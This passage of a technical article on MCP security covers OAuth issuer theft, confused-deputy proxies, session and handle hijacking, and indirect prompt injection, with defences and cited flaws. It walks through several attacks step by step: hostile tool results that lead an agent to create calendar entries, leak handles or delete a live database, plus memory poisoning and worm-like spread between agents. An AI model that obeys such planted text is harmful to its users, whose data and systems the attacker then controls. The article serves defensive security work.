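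The flaw was more serious for applications that sign in with their own credentials and no user present. These applications have no login page, so the hostile server could obtain their credentials as soon as they connected. The maintainers rated the flaw's severity 7.5 out of 10 for the two unattended sign-in methods and 6.5 for the interactive one.

Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 fix the flaw, which affects versions 1.9.1 to 1.29.1 and 2.0.0 to 2.1.1. For the two unattended methods, however, the advisory warns that "upgrading changes nothing until you also pass issuer=", a setting that names the login service the credentials belong to. Version 1.30.0 gives a warning about this, but Python hides warnings of that type by default. Developers should also delete stored client registrations once after upgrading, because the old ones are not tied to a particular login service. If the client may have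 connected to an untrusted server, they also need to replace the client secret and revoke existing tokens.

Belt publicly described the weakness about six months before the fix, after reporting it to Anthropic, which confirmed the analysis and closed the report as a duplicate. Zuplo's *MCP Python SDK 1.29.0* reported that that version of the SDK still had no issuer check on July 31, three days after the new specification required one.

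### How checking the issuer stops the theft

Every authorization server has an address, called its issuer, that identifies it. The server lists the issuer in its sign-in document and can include it again, in a field called `iss`, when it returns the authorization code. The client has to check both values.

If the attacker's document names the genuine login service as its issuer, the client must reject it, because that issuer doesn't match the attacker's address, where the client fetched the document. If the document names the attacker's own issuer, it passes, and the client records that issuer before opening the genuine login page. The genuine service then returns the code with its own name in `iss`. The client compares this with the issuer it recorded, finds a mismatch and stops before sending the code anywhere.

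Version 2026-07-28 makes most of this compulsory for clients, but it only recommends the part that authorization servers have to do.

| Rule | Applies to | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a sign-in document if its issuer doesn't match the one used to find it | Client | Required |
| Record the issuer before opening the browser, and compare it with `iss` if the response includes one | Client | Required |
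| Reject a response without `iss` if the authorization server's document promises one | Client | Required |
| Keep the credentials for each authorization server separate | Client | Required |
| Include `iss` in the response | Authorization server | Recommended |

If the genuine login service neither promises nor sends `iss`, the client is still allowed to continue, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* acknowledges that the check then provides no protection. *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses* (Lauber, 2026) proposed requiring the check but only recommending the field. The maintainers expect to make the field compulsory in a later version. Until then, an organisation can check that its login service's document sets `authorization_response_iss_parameter_supported` to `true`.

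Unattended sign-in has no browser step, so the client receives no `iss` value to compare. It can be safe only if it is configured in advance with the login service its credentials belong to, which is why the Python SDK has an extra `issuer` setting.

Issuer checks also don't protect against unsafe redirects. *MCP-SDK* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a flaw in the TypeScript kit, CVE-2026-111769, in which the client followed a redirect to another domain and sent its custom headers there, including any API key. With some kinds of redirect, it also sent the request body, which could contain a client secret. Updating the kit is enough to fix this flaw. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* lists a similar flaw in the Python kit.

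### A proxy that reuses earlier consent

The remaining failures are on the server's side, where an honest operator's mistake lets an attacker in. One such mistake is the confused deputy flaw in proxies that use a single client ID at an outside login service for all their MCP clients. An advisory for the FastMCP library from October 2025, republished by the Luxembourg incident response centre CIRCL, shows how this goes wrong with Entra ID, Microsoft's login service:

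1. The victim connects an ordinary MCP client through the proxy and approves access. Entra ID stores a cookie in the victim's browser, recording consent for the proxy's client ID.
2. The attacker registers a new client with the proxy and gives a redirect address on the attacker's own site. The proxy lets anyone register.
3. The attacker sends the victim a link that starts a sign-in for this new client.
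4. The victim clicks. Entra ID sees the familiar client ID and the cookie, skips the consent screen and returns a code to the proxy.
5. The proxy exchanges that code, creates an authorization code of its own and sends the victim's browser to the attacker's redirect address with it.
6. The attacker exchanges the code for an access token and uses the MCP server as the victim.

The victim clicks once and sees no consent prompt. PKCE does not help either, because the attacker started the sign-in and knows the one-time secret. Entra ID's record of consent was accurate, but it applied to the proxy as a whole rather than to each client behind it.

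Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* describes flaws in production remote MCP servers that allowed this type of account takeover. The company reported the flaws to vendors in July and August 2025, and the vendors fixed them by late September.

The proxy must ask the user for consent itself, separately for each client, before it sends the user to the outside login service. Cloudflare's *Securing MCP servers* says the consent page must show the client's name, the permissions it requests and the host that will receive the tokens. The host matters most, because an attacker can register a client under any name. The proxy must also prevent other sites from embedding the page, since they could trick the user into clicking "Allow".

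A consent page alone is not enough. In a second FastMCP flaw, described in an advisory carried by the security company Mondoo, the attacker approved the consent page in their own browser, copied the resulting GitHub login link and sent it to the victim. GitHub recognised the victim and returned them to the proxy, which didn't check that the same browser had given consent. The proxy must therefore set a random value in the browser after the user approves, and refuse any returning browser that doesn't have it. A value set before approval would not show that the user had consented.

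The proxy must accept a redirect address only if it exactly matches the registered one. If it accepts patterns, such as any page on a domain, an attacker may find a page there that forwards the authorization code. Exact matching works less well for desktop applications, which receive the code on localhost. A hostile program on the user's machine can present a well-known application's ID and listen on a localhost port, and the consent page will show that application's name. MCP's guidance suggests an additional warning for localhost addresses, though a user signing in to a desktop application expects to see one.

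### Tokens meant for another service

An authorization server normally issues an access token for a particular service, called the token's audience. Suppose a company's login service issues tokens for both a lunch-ordering tool and a payroll server. If the payroll server accepts any valid company token, anyone who runs or breaks into the lunch tool can collect its users' tokens and use them to read those users' payroll records.

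Cornelißen reports that the official TypeScript kit had no check to stop servers from accepting tokens issued for a different service. This flaw, CVE-2026-111771, was one of five the project announced on October 20, 2026. The fixed versions are 1.32.0 of the older package and 2.3.0 of the newer server package, but both leave the new check switched off. To turn it on, the developer has to tell the kit which audience to expect (`expectedResource`) and change the server's token-checking function so that it reports each token's audience. Doing only the first is safe but makes the server reject every request. Updating without making either change leaves the flaw in place with no visible sign.

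The specification also requires clients to name the intended MCP server in a `resource` field, both when they open the login page and when they collect the token. They must send it even if the authorization server ignores it, in which case the token may have no useful audience. An operator should therefore decode a real token and inspect its audience before relying on the check.

Some MCP servers forward the client's token to another service, a practice known as token passthrough. This saves the developer from arranging a second sign-in, but the specification forbids it. The other service may trust the token as though the MCP server had checked it, and its logs may not show which program made the request. Someone who steals a token can use the MCP server as a relay to that service. An MCP server that needs an outside service should get its own token for that service. Checking each token's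 audience makes accidental passthrough difficult, since a token issued for the MCP server should not work anywhere else.

### Narrow permissions and unattended agents

OAuth expresses permissions as scopes, such as `files:read`. An MCP client should start by requesting the scopes that the server lists when it first refuses a request. If the refusal lists none, the client requests every scope in the server's general list, so an operator should keep that list short.

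When the agent later calls a tool that needs scopes the agent lacks, the server should refuse with an error naming all the scopes the call requires. The client then asks the user to approve these along with the ones it already has, and should give up after a few attempts. An agent that only reads files will never hold permission to change them, so a thief who steals its token cannot change them either.

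When a model chooses the calls, hostile text can lead it to call a tool that needs a wider scope. The user then sees a genuine approval page for a request the attacker caused. The page shows the access requested but not the reason for it. Users who get an unexpected request for more access should check what the agent has just read.

Scopes are also coarse. Tigera, which sells a product for controlling agents, compares a scope to a key to a building: it lets the holder in but doesn't limit what they do inside. A payments scope may cover both a small refund and a large transfer. The token identifies the host application, not the agent, so if 200 agents share a host, the server cannot determine from the token which one made a call.

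Almost all the problems in these cases were already familiar from the web. Missing authentication, request forgery and command injection are decades old, and Belt calls the credential theft a classic OAuth attack. Agents make these problems worse mainly by removing the person who might have noticed them. An unattended client can discover a login service, sign in and start calling tools before anyone checks an address. If an agent can edit its own configuration, an attacker may even be able to use hostile text to choose the server.

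An unattended agent should have no choices to make during sign-in. Its developer can set the list of servers, the login service for each one and the scopes in advance. If a server requires wider permissions, the specification allows a client that acts on its own behalf to abandon the request, and an unattended agent should do so by default.

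## Protecting sessions and state handles

A remote server has to keep users' work separate even when every user signs in properly. It may need to track a shopping basket or an open browser between requests, and which user it belongs to. In protocol versions up to 2025-11-25, a server using Streamable HTTP could give a connecting client a session ID, which the client returned in a header with each later request. Version 2026-07-28 removed that header, so servers now rely on state handles that the model copies from call to call.

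Anyone who obtains one of these identifiers may be able to use another person's session or basket. A server that requires sign-in can prevent this by using the access token on each request to check that the person asking owns the identifier. Some of the official development kits left this check out.

### Two attacks that use a session ID

Guidance from the Model Context Protocol project, written for protocol versions that have sessions, describes two attacks. The first, impersonation, closely resembles stealing a web cookie. After the victim signs in and the server creates a session, the attacker obtains the session ID and uses it to call the server's tools. If the server accepts the ID as proof of identity, it carries out those calls as if the victim had made them.

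In the second attack, called session hijack prompt injection, the attacker uses the session ID to send text to the victim's agent. The attack exploits the way large services split work among several copies of a server. A client's requests may reach different copies, so the copies share a queue of outgoing messages, each labelled with a session ID.

1. The victim's client connects to server A, which issues a session ID and keeps a stream open for messages to the client.
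2. The attacker, who has learned or guessed the ID, sends a request with it to server B.
3. Server B puts the resulting message in the shared queue under the victim's session ID.
4. Server A looks in the queue for messages with that ID, finds the attacker's and sends it down the victim's stream.
5. The victim's host adds the message to the context, and the model may follow it.

The guidance describes two ways to produce such a message. The attacker can make a call and break the connection before the answer arrives. If the server lets clients resume interrupted streams, the victim's client may then collect the answer. Alternatively, the attacker can make a call that changes which tools the server offers, so that the victim's agent has tools its user did not know about.

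This second attack has no close equivalent in a browser session. A web server normally answers each request on the connection that made it, so replies to a cookie thief's requests go to the thief. The thief could change the victim's stored data or, on a chat site, send a message to the victim's screen, but the browser would only display that text unless another flaw in the site let it run as code. An agent may treat the text as an instruction, and it may have tools from other servers to carry it out. A session ID can therefore be worth stealing even if the server handles only public data, such as weather reports.

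To prevent both attacks, the guidance recommends storing session data under a combination of the user's ID, taken from the access token, and the session ID. Suppose Alice's session ID is `7f3a`. Server A then looks for her messages under `alice:7f3a`. An attacker signed in as Mallory can still present `7f3a`, but server B will file the message under `mallory:7f3a`, so it will never reach Alice.

The guidance only recommends this combination. It requires servers with sign-in to verify every request and never use sessions for authentication. A developer could easily take that to mean only checking that each token is valid, and the server would then accept Mallory's valid token together with Alice's session ID.

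### Flaws in the development kits

The official Python kit had this flaw. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-52869* (2026), the kit's HTTP transports matched requests to sessions by session ID alone. Any signed-in user who knew another user's session ID could inject messages into that user's session. Version 1.27.2 fixed the flaw, so developers who have upgraded to 1.30.0 because of the kit's sign-in flaw already have the fix.

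Before version 0.9.2, the flaw in the Ruby kit let someone with a valid session ID take over the victim's stream and intercept everything the server sent in real time (GCVE, *CVE-2026-33946*, 2026). This is a third use for a stolen ID, in addition to the two in the guidance, because the attacker did not have to call a tool or plant a message. GitHub rated the flaw's severity 8.2 out of 10, and the US vulnerability database rated it 5.9. They used different versions of the scoring system, and the US database also rated the attack as harder to carry out.

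In both kits, the attacker first had to get an ID, and the third case shows one way to do that. Oat++ is a C++ web framework, and oatpp-mcp is its MCP add-on. *CVE-2025-6515 Prompt Hijacking Attack* (2025), from the software security company JFrog, describes how the add-on used the memory address of each session's data as the session ID. Programs often reuse memory addresses, so an attacker could open and close many sessions, record their IDs and wait for the server to give the same IDs to other people.

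The add-on used HTTP with server-sent events, a web transport that MCP deprecated in version 2025-03-26. The client opens a stream to receive answers and sends its requests separately, to an address containing the session ID. When the attacker sent a request to that address, the server put the answer in the victim's stream, alongside the answers to the victim's own requests.

Most clients accept only answers with the numbers they expect, but they usually count upwards from a low number. The attacker could send many requests with low numbers until one matched. JFrog demonstrated this with a Claude client connected to a test server that recommended Python packages. When the user asked for an image-processing package, Claude presented the one the attacker had chosen and dropped the genuine answer.

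JFrog reported no success rate. The attacker needs network access to a server running the older transport and must also make the server itself produce the harmful text. That was easy with a test server built to return package names, and would be just as easy with any tool that repeats part of its input. It would be hard with a tool that returns only a temperature.

### Answers sent to the wrong client

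The fourth flaw, CVE-2026-111770 in the official TypeScript kit, needed no stolen ID and could leak data without an attacker. Each client numbers its requests to match them to the answers. According to Cornelißen, the kit's clients all start at 0, so two clients will routinely have requests with the same number waiting at the same time. If a developer had created one server object at startup and used it for everyone, the kit could send one client's answer to another.

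Servers built from the official instructions probably have this flaw, because until the fix, the examples for four of the kit's add-on packages created a single shared object in this way. The flaw affects versions 2.0.0 to 2.2.0 of the newer server package when more than one client can reach the server over HTTP. Version 2.3.0 prevents the object from being shared, so an affected server stops working properly after the update until its developer changes the code. The usual change is to create a new server object for each request, which also closes the flaw on the older versions.

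Removing sessions from the protocol does not remove this problem. Under version 2026-07-28, a client must not reuse a request number while its earlier request is waiting, but two clients may still both use 0. Servers with session IDs switched off were also vulnerable, so the repaired kit makes them reject a second request on a shared connection object. Cornelißen does not say whether the flaw affected requests made under version 2026-07-28. Because the shared object causes the flaw, developers should check for one whichever protocol version their clients use.

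The same kind of mistake had already occurred in the kit's older package. GCVE's *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026), published in February, describes data leaking between clients when a developer reused the server object or its connection object, and says this was most common in servers that kept no sessions. Cornelißen lists the older package as safe from version 1.26.0, so the problem returned when the project released the newer package.

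Version 2026-07-28 also introduces a new way for one user's data to reach someone else. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* explains that servers must now mark tool lists and resource contents as `public` or `private` to tell shared caches whether they may store them. If a developer marks a personal document as public, a cache between the clients and the server could serve it to another user. A sensible test is to sign in as two users with different data, send both clients' requests at the same time with the same request numbers, and check that each client receives only its own answers.

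### How long an ID has to be

The guidance requires session IDs that an attacker cannot predict, and JFrog recommends at least 128 random bits. An ID with *n* random bits has 2ⁿ possible values. If a service has a million live sessions, an attacker needs about 2ⁿ ÷ 1,000,000 guesses on average to find one of them. At a million guesses a second, that takes about 2ⁿ ÷ 10¹² seconds.

- With 32 bits, there are about 4.3 billion possible IDs. The attacker needs about 4,300 guesses, which take 4 milliseconds.
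- With 64 bits, the attacker needs about 18 trillion guesses, which take seven months.
- With 128 bits, the attacker needs about 3.4 × 10³² guesses, which take around 10¹⁹ years. That is hundreds of millions of times the age of the universe.

A rate limit cannot make a short ID safe. Few servers would answer a million requests a second from one attacker, but even a limit of 100 guesses a second would only extend the 32-bit case to 43 seconds.

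The calculation assumes that the IDs are random. The Oat++ add-on made its 64-bit IDs from memory addresses, and their length didn't help because the attacker could get IDs from the server that it would later reuse. Length also doesn't help once an ID leaks, because the attacker no longer has to guess. An ID in a web address can end up in a server's logs. The redirect flaw in the TypeScript kit, CVE-2026-111769, exposed session IDs as well as API keys.

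| Flaw | Would a random 128-bit ID have stopped it? | Would checking the ID's owner have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| oatpp-mcp: the server reuses IDs the attacker has seen | Yes, unless an ID leaked in some other way | Yes, if users had to sign in |
| Ruby kit: anyone with the ID can take over the stream | Only against guessing | Yes, if users had to sign in |
| Python kit: the ID works with another user's token | Only against guessing | Yes |
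| TypeScript kit: answers go to the wrong client | No | No, because each request already has the right owner |

The server must check the ID and the principal, the authenticated user or program making the request, on every call. A check at the start of the session is not enough, because an attacker could use a stolen ID later. The server should take the principal from the validated token and never from a tool argument, which the model or an attacker could fill in. It should compare the principal with the owner it recorded when it created the ID. If they differ, it should return the same error as for an ID that does not exist, so that an attacker can't find out which IDs exist.

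The check can only distinguish users who have separate identities. If a company's agents all sign in with one service account, the server treats them as a single principal and will accept an ID issued to one agent from any of the others. Agents that handle different people's data therefore need separate identities, or have to sign in on behalf of the person they are working for.

### The tokens stolen from Mittwald

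In autumn 2026 an attacker broke into Mittwald, a German web-hosting company, through an MCP server that let customers' AI assistants manage their websites. Martin (2026) reports in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* that the attacker compromised 56 customer projects and went undetected for eight days.

The attacker first tested the flaw on October 21, then spent several days behaving like an ordinary customer. On October 27 the attacker registered a new account and exploited the flaw five minutes later. Mittwald noticed unusual activity on November 4 and switched the server off. Mittwald suspects that the attacker used AI tools because some steps followed each other within seconds, but an ordinary script could have been as fast.

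The attacker stole what Mittwald calls session tokens, but these were probably not MCP session IDs. The security engineer Marc David summarises Mittwald's FAQ about the incident in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (2026). According to the FAQ, each token opened mStudio, Mittwald's control panel, with the customer's own rights. The attacker could therefore reach every project that the customer could. An MCP session ID identifies a connection to an MCP server and would not normally open a separate control panel.

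The tokens were more likely login credentials that passed through the MCP server or were stored there. The server handled credentials that worked elsewhere. According to Mittwald's documentation, customers could connect an assistant through OAuth or with an API token created in mStudio, which the server checked against Mittwald's own API. The stolen tokens do not seem to have been API keys either, because Mittwald blocked those separately as a precaution.

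If this reading is right, the defences described so far would not have protected Mittwald's customers. The attacker read the tokens and did not need to guess them. Checking the principal would also have failed, because the server identifies the principal by the login token. Two-factor authentication protects the login, but the customers had already completed that step when they received their tokens. Moving to the July 2026 protocol would not have helped either, because it removes session IDs but leaves login credentials in place.

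Narrower tokens would have limited the damage. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mittwald*, advises customers of similar services to check whether they can restrict a token to particular projects or to read-only access. A short token lifetime would also have helped, although an attacker who could keep reading new tokens over several days could have replaced the expired ones.

Mittwald revoked all the tokens, but this could not remove any access the attacker had already set up. The company told anyone who had used the MCP server since October 27 to look for unfamiliar SSH users and keys, which allow remote logins, and to replace the passwords stored in their projects. A second attack, on the night of November 11 to 12, exploited a flaw in the company's website. Mittwald found no sign that this attack reached its internal systems.

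By November 13 Mittwald had not described the flaw in its MCP server or said whether it was in its own code or in an MCP library. The case therefore shows how much a server that handles customers' credentials can expose, but not which programming mistake to avoid.

### Why the July 2026 version removed sessions

MCP's maintainers removed sessions mainly because sessions did not work well, not because of hijacking. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal behind the change, gives three practical reasons.

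Developers could not predict how long a session would last. ChatGPT started a new one for every tool call, most desktop applications kept one for as long as they were open, and web clients usually started one each time the page loaded. A developer who stored a shopping basket in the session could find it empty at the next call, or shared between unrelated conversations.

Sessions also made tool lists hard to reuse. A server could offer different tools in different sessions, so a client had to request a new list for each session. An agent that started ten helper agents, each connected to the same five servers, would need 50 tool lists, when five would have been enough without sessions.

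Finally, a session could hold only one of each kind of state, such as one basket and one browser. Suppose several helper agents shopping for the same order need to share a basket but use separate browsers. If they share a session, they interfere with each other's browsing, but they can't share the basket if each has its own session.

To estimate how much the change would break, the proposal used a language model to classify a random sample of 1,000 open-source MCP servers. In 90.0% of them, the application code did not refer to session IDs, and another 6.3% referred to them only in standard set-up code. The remaining 3.7% used the IDs for their own purposes: 2.5% stored application data under them, 0.7% used them to route requests, and 0.5% tied sign-in data to them.

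The survey is reasonable evidence that few open-source projects would need much rewriting, but it is little help in estimating how many servers were open to hijacking. A development kit can create session IDs and use them to route requests without the application's code mentioning them, and the flaws in the Python and Ruby kits were in the kits' own code. The sample also excludes closed commercial services and gives a hobby project the same weight as a server with thousands of users. Local stdio servers never used these session IDs, so any in the sample would have raised the share of projects that don't mention them.

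The new version removes the protocol features that session hijack prompt injection relied on. Servers no longer keep a general stream for each session, and clients can't resume an interrupted stream. If a connection breaks, the client has to send its request again as a new one. A call can no longer change the tool list as a side effect. A server can still show different tools to different principals, but it can't vary them by connection.

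Older versions remain in use because the maintainers did not release a version that supported both designs. A server that depends on sessions can stay on an older version until its developer rewrites it, and a client that supports both versions will use the older one with that server. Development kits that support several versions keep the old session code for this purpose, so installing a new kit does not by itself remove session IDs.

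An operator can check whether a server still creates sessions for older clients by connecting with one and looking for an `Mcp-Session-Id` header in the response. If the header is there, someone could hijack those sessions, so the server still needs the owner check.

Sessions may also survive outside the protocol. Some gateways accept web connections and start a separate local server for each one, and they used the session ID to tell these servers apart. Alexander suggests that gateways could instead use the principal, or their own cookie or header. A cookie used this way is in effect a new session ID, so the gateway needs to check its owner in the same way.

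### How a state handle works

Under the new version, a shop's server can offer a tool called `create_basket`, which returns a handle such as `bsk_a1b2c3`. The model passes this handle to `add_item` and later to `checkout`. An agent can create two baskets, or share one basket among several helpers that each open their own browser. MCP treats a handle as ordinary text, which appears first in a result and later in an argument.

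Many established services work this way. GitHub's MCP server returns a number when an agent creates a pull request, and the agent uses that number to update or merge it. A stranger who knows the number still has no rights over a private project, because GitHub also checks who is making the request.

Alexander recommends the same check for any server with sign-in. For servers without sign-in, where anyone who has the handle can use it, the proposal recommends handles with at least 128 random bits and a limited lifetime. The protocol doesn't require this, so a server with short, permanent handles still complies.

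Developers should not copy the proposal's example handle. If `a1b2c3` stands for six random lower-case letters and digits, there are about 2.2 billion possibilities, and the attacker in the earlier calculation would find a live basket in about 2 milliseconds. The proposal also gives version 4 UUIDs, a common type of random identifier, as an example of 128-bit security, although they have only 122 random bits. Guessing one would still take more than 10¹⁷ years.

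Under the proposal, servers should also report that a handle has expired, so that the model can create a new basket. A server with sign-in should report this only to the handle's owner. Otherwise, an attacker could learn from the error that a guessed handle had once been valid.

### Stealing a handle or replacing it

Unlike a session ID, which travels in a header outside the model's context, a handle has to be in the context. It can also end up in saved chats, in prompts for helper agents and in anything the user copies and pastes. One objection to the new design is that handle hijacking will replace session hijacking and be easier for attackers.

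Alexander accepts that handles are more exposed but calls this "a change in exposure surface, not a new class of vulnerability". The proposal cites the Python kit, where a leaked session ID already let any other signed-in user take over the session. Servers already needed to check the owner under the old design, and the new one makes that more obvious. The proposal compares handles to the ID of a Google document, which appears in the browser's history but is useless to anyone without permission to open the document.

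This works well against theft from servers with sign-in, but less well for servers without it, which made up more than half of the remote servers in Aleinikov's count. An attacker can place instructions in a web page for the model to include its basket handle in the next search query, and can then use the handle directly. The same attack would not have worked with a session ID, because the model had no ID to reveal. Making the handle long and random does not help, because the model copies it in full. A server that stores anything valuable should therefore require sign-in.

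An attacker can also replace a handle instead of stealing one, by injecting text that says the basket has moved and gives the model a handle the attacker chose. The victim's agent then presents that handle with the victim's valid token. Whether the owner check prevents this depends on who has access to the object the handle names.

| Who presents which handle | What a server that checks access on every call does |
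|---|---|
| The attacker presents Alice's handle with the attacker's own token | Refuses |
| The attacker presents Alice's handle to a server without sign-in | Accepts, because it has no principal to check |
| Alice's agent presents the handle of the attacker's private document | Refuses |
| Alice's agent presents the handle of a document the attacker has shared with Alice | Accepts |
| Alice's agent presents Alice's own handle because hostile text told it to | Accepts |

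The fourth row matters for any service that lets users share objects. The attacker creates a document, gives Alice permission to edit it, and plants an instruction for her agent to save its notes there. Because Alice has access, the server accepts the call, and the attacker can read whatever the agent writes. A server can reduce this risk by keeping temporary objects private to the principal that created them. For objects that users need to share, the host could warn the user before an agent writes to one that belongs to someone else.

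Alexander's reply does not fully cover this attack. Under the old design, the client attached the session ID, so hostile text could not make the model switch to another session. Under the new design, the model chooses which basket or browser to use, and an attacker may influence that choice. Agents have always had this weakness with file names and pull request numbers, but it now also applies to data that used to be tied to a session.

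### Returned request state and task IDs

Two other identifiers also replace some uses of sessions. A server sometimes needs more information during a call, such as the user's confirmation before it deletes a file. Under version 2026-07-28, the server asks for this the same way it requests sampling, and the client repeats the original request with the answer attached. To connect the two requests, the server can put an identifier or other data in the `requestState` field, which the client sends back with the answer.

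Because this data passes through the client, the server can't assume that it comes back unchanged. Suppose the request state contains the name of the file to delete and a note that the user has permission. If the server accepts the state without checking it, someone with their own client can edit both. If the server only checks that the data is genuine, Mallory may be able to send back state that the server created for Alice. Someone could also get approval to delete a harmless file and attach that approval to a request to delete a different one.

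A server can prevent these attacks by adding a cryptographic signature that covers the principal, the tool, its arguments and an expiry time, then checking all of them when the request returns. A signature alone does not stop someone from using the same approval twice, so for a payment the server should also record each approval it has accepted. The server can instead keep all the data itself and send out only a random identifier, which then needs the same owner check as a handle. The client can return request state without showing it to the model, so an attacker has less opportunity to read or change it through hostile text than with a handle.

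A task ID identifies a job that takes too long to finish within one request. The client uses the ID to check whether the job is done and, under the July 2026 design, to send the job more input. If the server does not check who owns the task, anyone with the ID may be able to read the result or influence the work.

The TypeScript kit had a flaw of this kind, CVE-2026-111767. In versions 1.24.0 to 1.31.0, its experimental task feature did not tie tasks to the session that created them. The flaw affects only servers that use the `taskStore` option, and updating to version 1.32.0 fixes it.

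The July 2026 version moved tasks from the core protocol to an optional extension. The new design has no request for listing tasks, which removes one way to collect other people's task IDs. It also has no session to tie a task to, so a developer who moves to it has to record the principal as the task's owner. On a server without sign-in, a task ID needs the same length and limited lifetime as a handle.

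### A valid handle from a misled agent

Suppose Alice's coding agent is connected to a database server that follows all this advice. The agent has opened two connections, one to a test database and one to the company's live database, and both handles are in its context. Alice asks it to fix a bug. An attacker wrote the bug report, claiming that the fault appears only in the live data and that the agent should clear the customer table before testing.

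The attacker does not need to know either handle. The model can identify which one belongs to the live database, and it passes that handle to the tool that deletes records. The server finds that the token is valid, the handle is live and belongs to Alice, and Alice has permission to delete records, so it deletes the table.

Neither longer handles nor shorter lifetimes would help, because the agent is using a handle it needs for its work. The same attack could succeed under the old protocol if the session was connected to the live database. But if Alice had used that session only for the test database, the agent would have had no live connection to switch to.

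The server can restore some of that protection by fixing each handle's limits when it creates the handle. The proposal recommends setting options at creation, as in `create_context(cluster="staging")`, mainly to save a request and avoid half-configured state, but the same pattern can also make a connection read-only. These limits help only if the agent can't create a more powerful handle in response to hostile text, so the server should require Alice's approval before it opens a connection that can change live data.

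An approval request should describe the object in words Alice will recognise. If it shows only a random handle, she can't tell the test database from the live one, much as users of the WhatsApp server saw a phone number they were unlikely to check. The server can look up what each handle refers to, so it can name the live database and show how many records the call would delete. It should take these details from its own data rather than from the model's explanation, which hostile text may have influenced.

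## Handling untrusted content that tools return

The bug report that sent Alice's agent to the live database could have come through a server that was working correctly. A tool that fetches emails, web pages or support tickets returns text written by other people, some of them strangers. Vetting can keep out malicious servers, but a trustworthy, well-secured server will still deliver a malicious email because the user asked for the mail.

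Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker's text reaches the model through material it reads while doing a task. In a direct attack, the person typing to the model tries to override its rules. NIST, the US standards agency, also calls the indirect kind agent hijacking.

### From an email to a calendar entry

In this harmless example, Alice's assistant is connected to a mail server and a calendar server, both honest and up to date.

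1. A stranger emails Alice about a trade fair. One sentence asks any assistant reading the message to put "Sandwich day" in the calendar for Friday.
2. Alice asks for a summary of her unread mail. The model calls the mail server's reading tool, and the client attaches Alice's access token.
3. The mail server checks the token and returns the text of the messages.
4. The host adds this result to the context, a few lines below Alice's request.
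5. The model decides what to do next. It should write the summary. If it takes the stranger's sentence as part of the job, it calls `create_event` with the title "Sandwich day" and Friday's date.
6. The client sends the call with Alice's token for the calendar, and the calendar server creates the entry.

The worst result here is an unexplained calendar entry on Friday. If the agent used an outbound tool instead of the calendar, the same steps could send out a contract. The usual checks all pass because none of them establishes who wanted the calendar entry.

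| Check | What it establishes | Why the attack passes |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Alice allowed this client to use both servers | She did |
| Encryption | Nobody read or changed the messages on the way | The stranger's sentence arrives exactly as written |
| Schema for the mail tool's result | The body of each email is text | An instruction is also text |
| Input schema for the calendar tool | The title is text and the date is valid | "Sandwich day" and Friday both qualify |

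EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a real attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, also began with an email. Cross (2026) recounts in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that it could extract data without any action by the user.

The software between the server and the model rarely protects against hostile tool results. Shaikh and Montaruli found that agent frameworks add tool results to the context with no more checking than they give tool descriptions. The study's attack success rates are a poor measure of attacks through tool results, though, because 26 of its 45 scenarios put the hostile text in a tool description.

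Signing each message would not solve the problem either. Maloyan and Namiot proposed an extension to MCP that adds message signatures and asks the user's permission before data passes from one server to another. In their tests on 2024 models, it cut the success rate of indirect injection from 47.8% to 18.4%. The signatures can't explain much of that drop, since an uncompromised mail server would sign the stranger's email too. Asking for permission probably accounts for most of it.

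### Text that persists or spreads

Many hosts let an agent save notes for later conversations. If the stranger's email says that Alice likes a reminder every Friday, the model may save this as one of her preferences. The host then loads the note into unrelated conversations, where it looks like something Alice said. Deleting the email does not remove the note.

In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that hostile content could plant a memory in ChatGPT that made the Mac application send the user's later conversations to a server he controlled. OpenAI blocked the route used to send the data.

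Sampling lets a server write prompts for the host's model. Maloyan and Namiot found that between 31.7% and 44.6% of attacks through sampling persisted across sessions, depending on the model. They also found that attacks from a compromised server spread more often in larger set-ups, reaching other servers' operations 34.2% of the time with two servers connected and 72.4% of the time with five. Current models would probably do better, but adding servers would still increase the risk because each one gives the attacker more tools to misuse.

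Hostile text can also travel between agents. A helper agent that summarises a web page may copy hostile text from the page into its report, and the main agent may trust the report more than it would have trusted the page. If the text tells each agent to repeat it in outgoing messages, it can spread like a computer worm. Shaikh and Montaruli cite a demonstration by Cohen and colleagues in which a worm spread through AI applications without anyone clicking a link.

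A host can record where each memory came from and show new ones to the user. It can also refuse to save any memory once a conversation contains untrusted text, which is safer but prevents it from saving memories in most conversations that involve email or browsing. When one agent reports to another, a sensible rule is for the recipient to trust the report no more than the least trustworthy text the reporting agent has read.

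### Training models to rank their sources

Developers try to teach models which sources of instructions to prioritize, a method OpenAI described in 2024 as the "instruction hierarchy". They train the model on conversations in which sources conflict, and reward it for following the one with more authority. The system's rules come first, then the user's requests, and text from tools has no authority of its own. A well-trained model would tell Alice that the email asked for a calendar entry, but would not create one.

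OpenAI built an automated attacker called GPT-Red to find the cases that training has missed. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of indirect injection scenarios from a public contest, while human attackers succeeded in 13%. Testing a model only with human attackers may therefore miss the strongest available attacks.

OpenAI's figures show that indirect attacks are much harder to stop than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones in August 2026. By October, according to Cross, GPT-6 Sol failed on 0.01% of direct attacks and 2.87% of indirect ones, so indirect attacks succeeded nearly 300 times as often. One likely reason is that a model can learn to refuse a user who contradicts the developer, but it can't ignore tool results, because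 it needs them to do the task.

Security company Gray Swan, which runs public attack contests, has a benchmark that can be used to compare developers. It contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, covering coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 5 on this benchmark in July 2026. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) gives the scores after one and 15 attempts.

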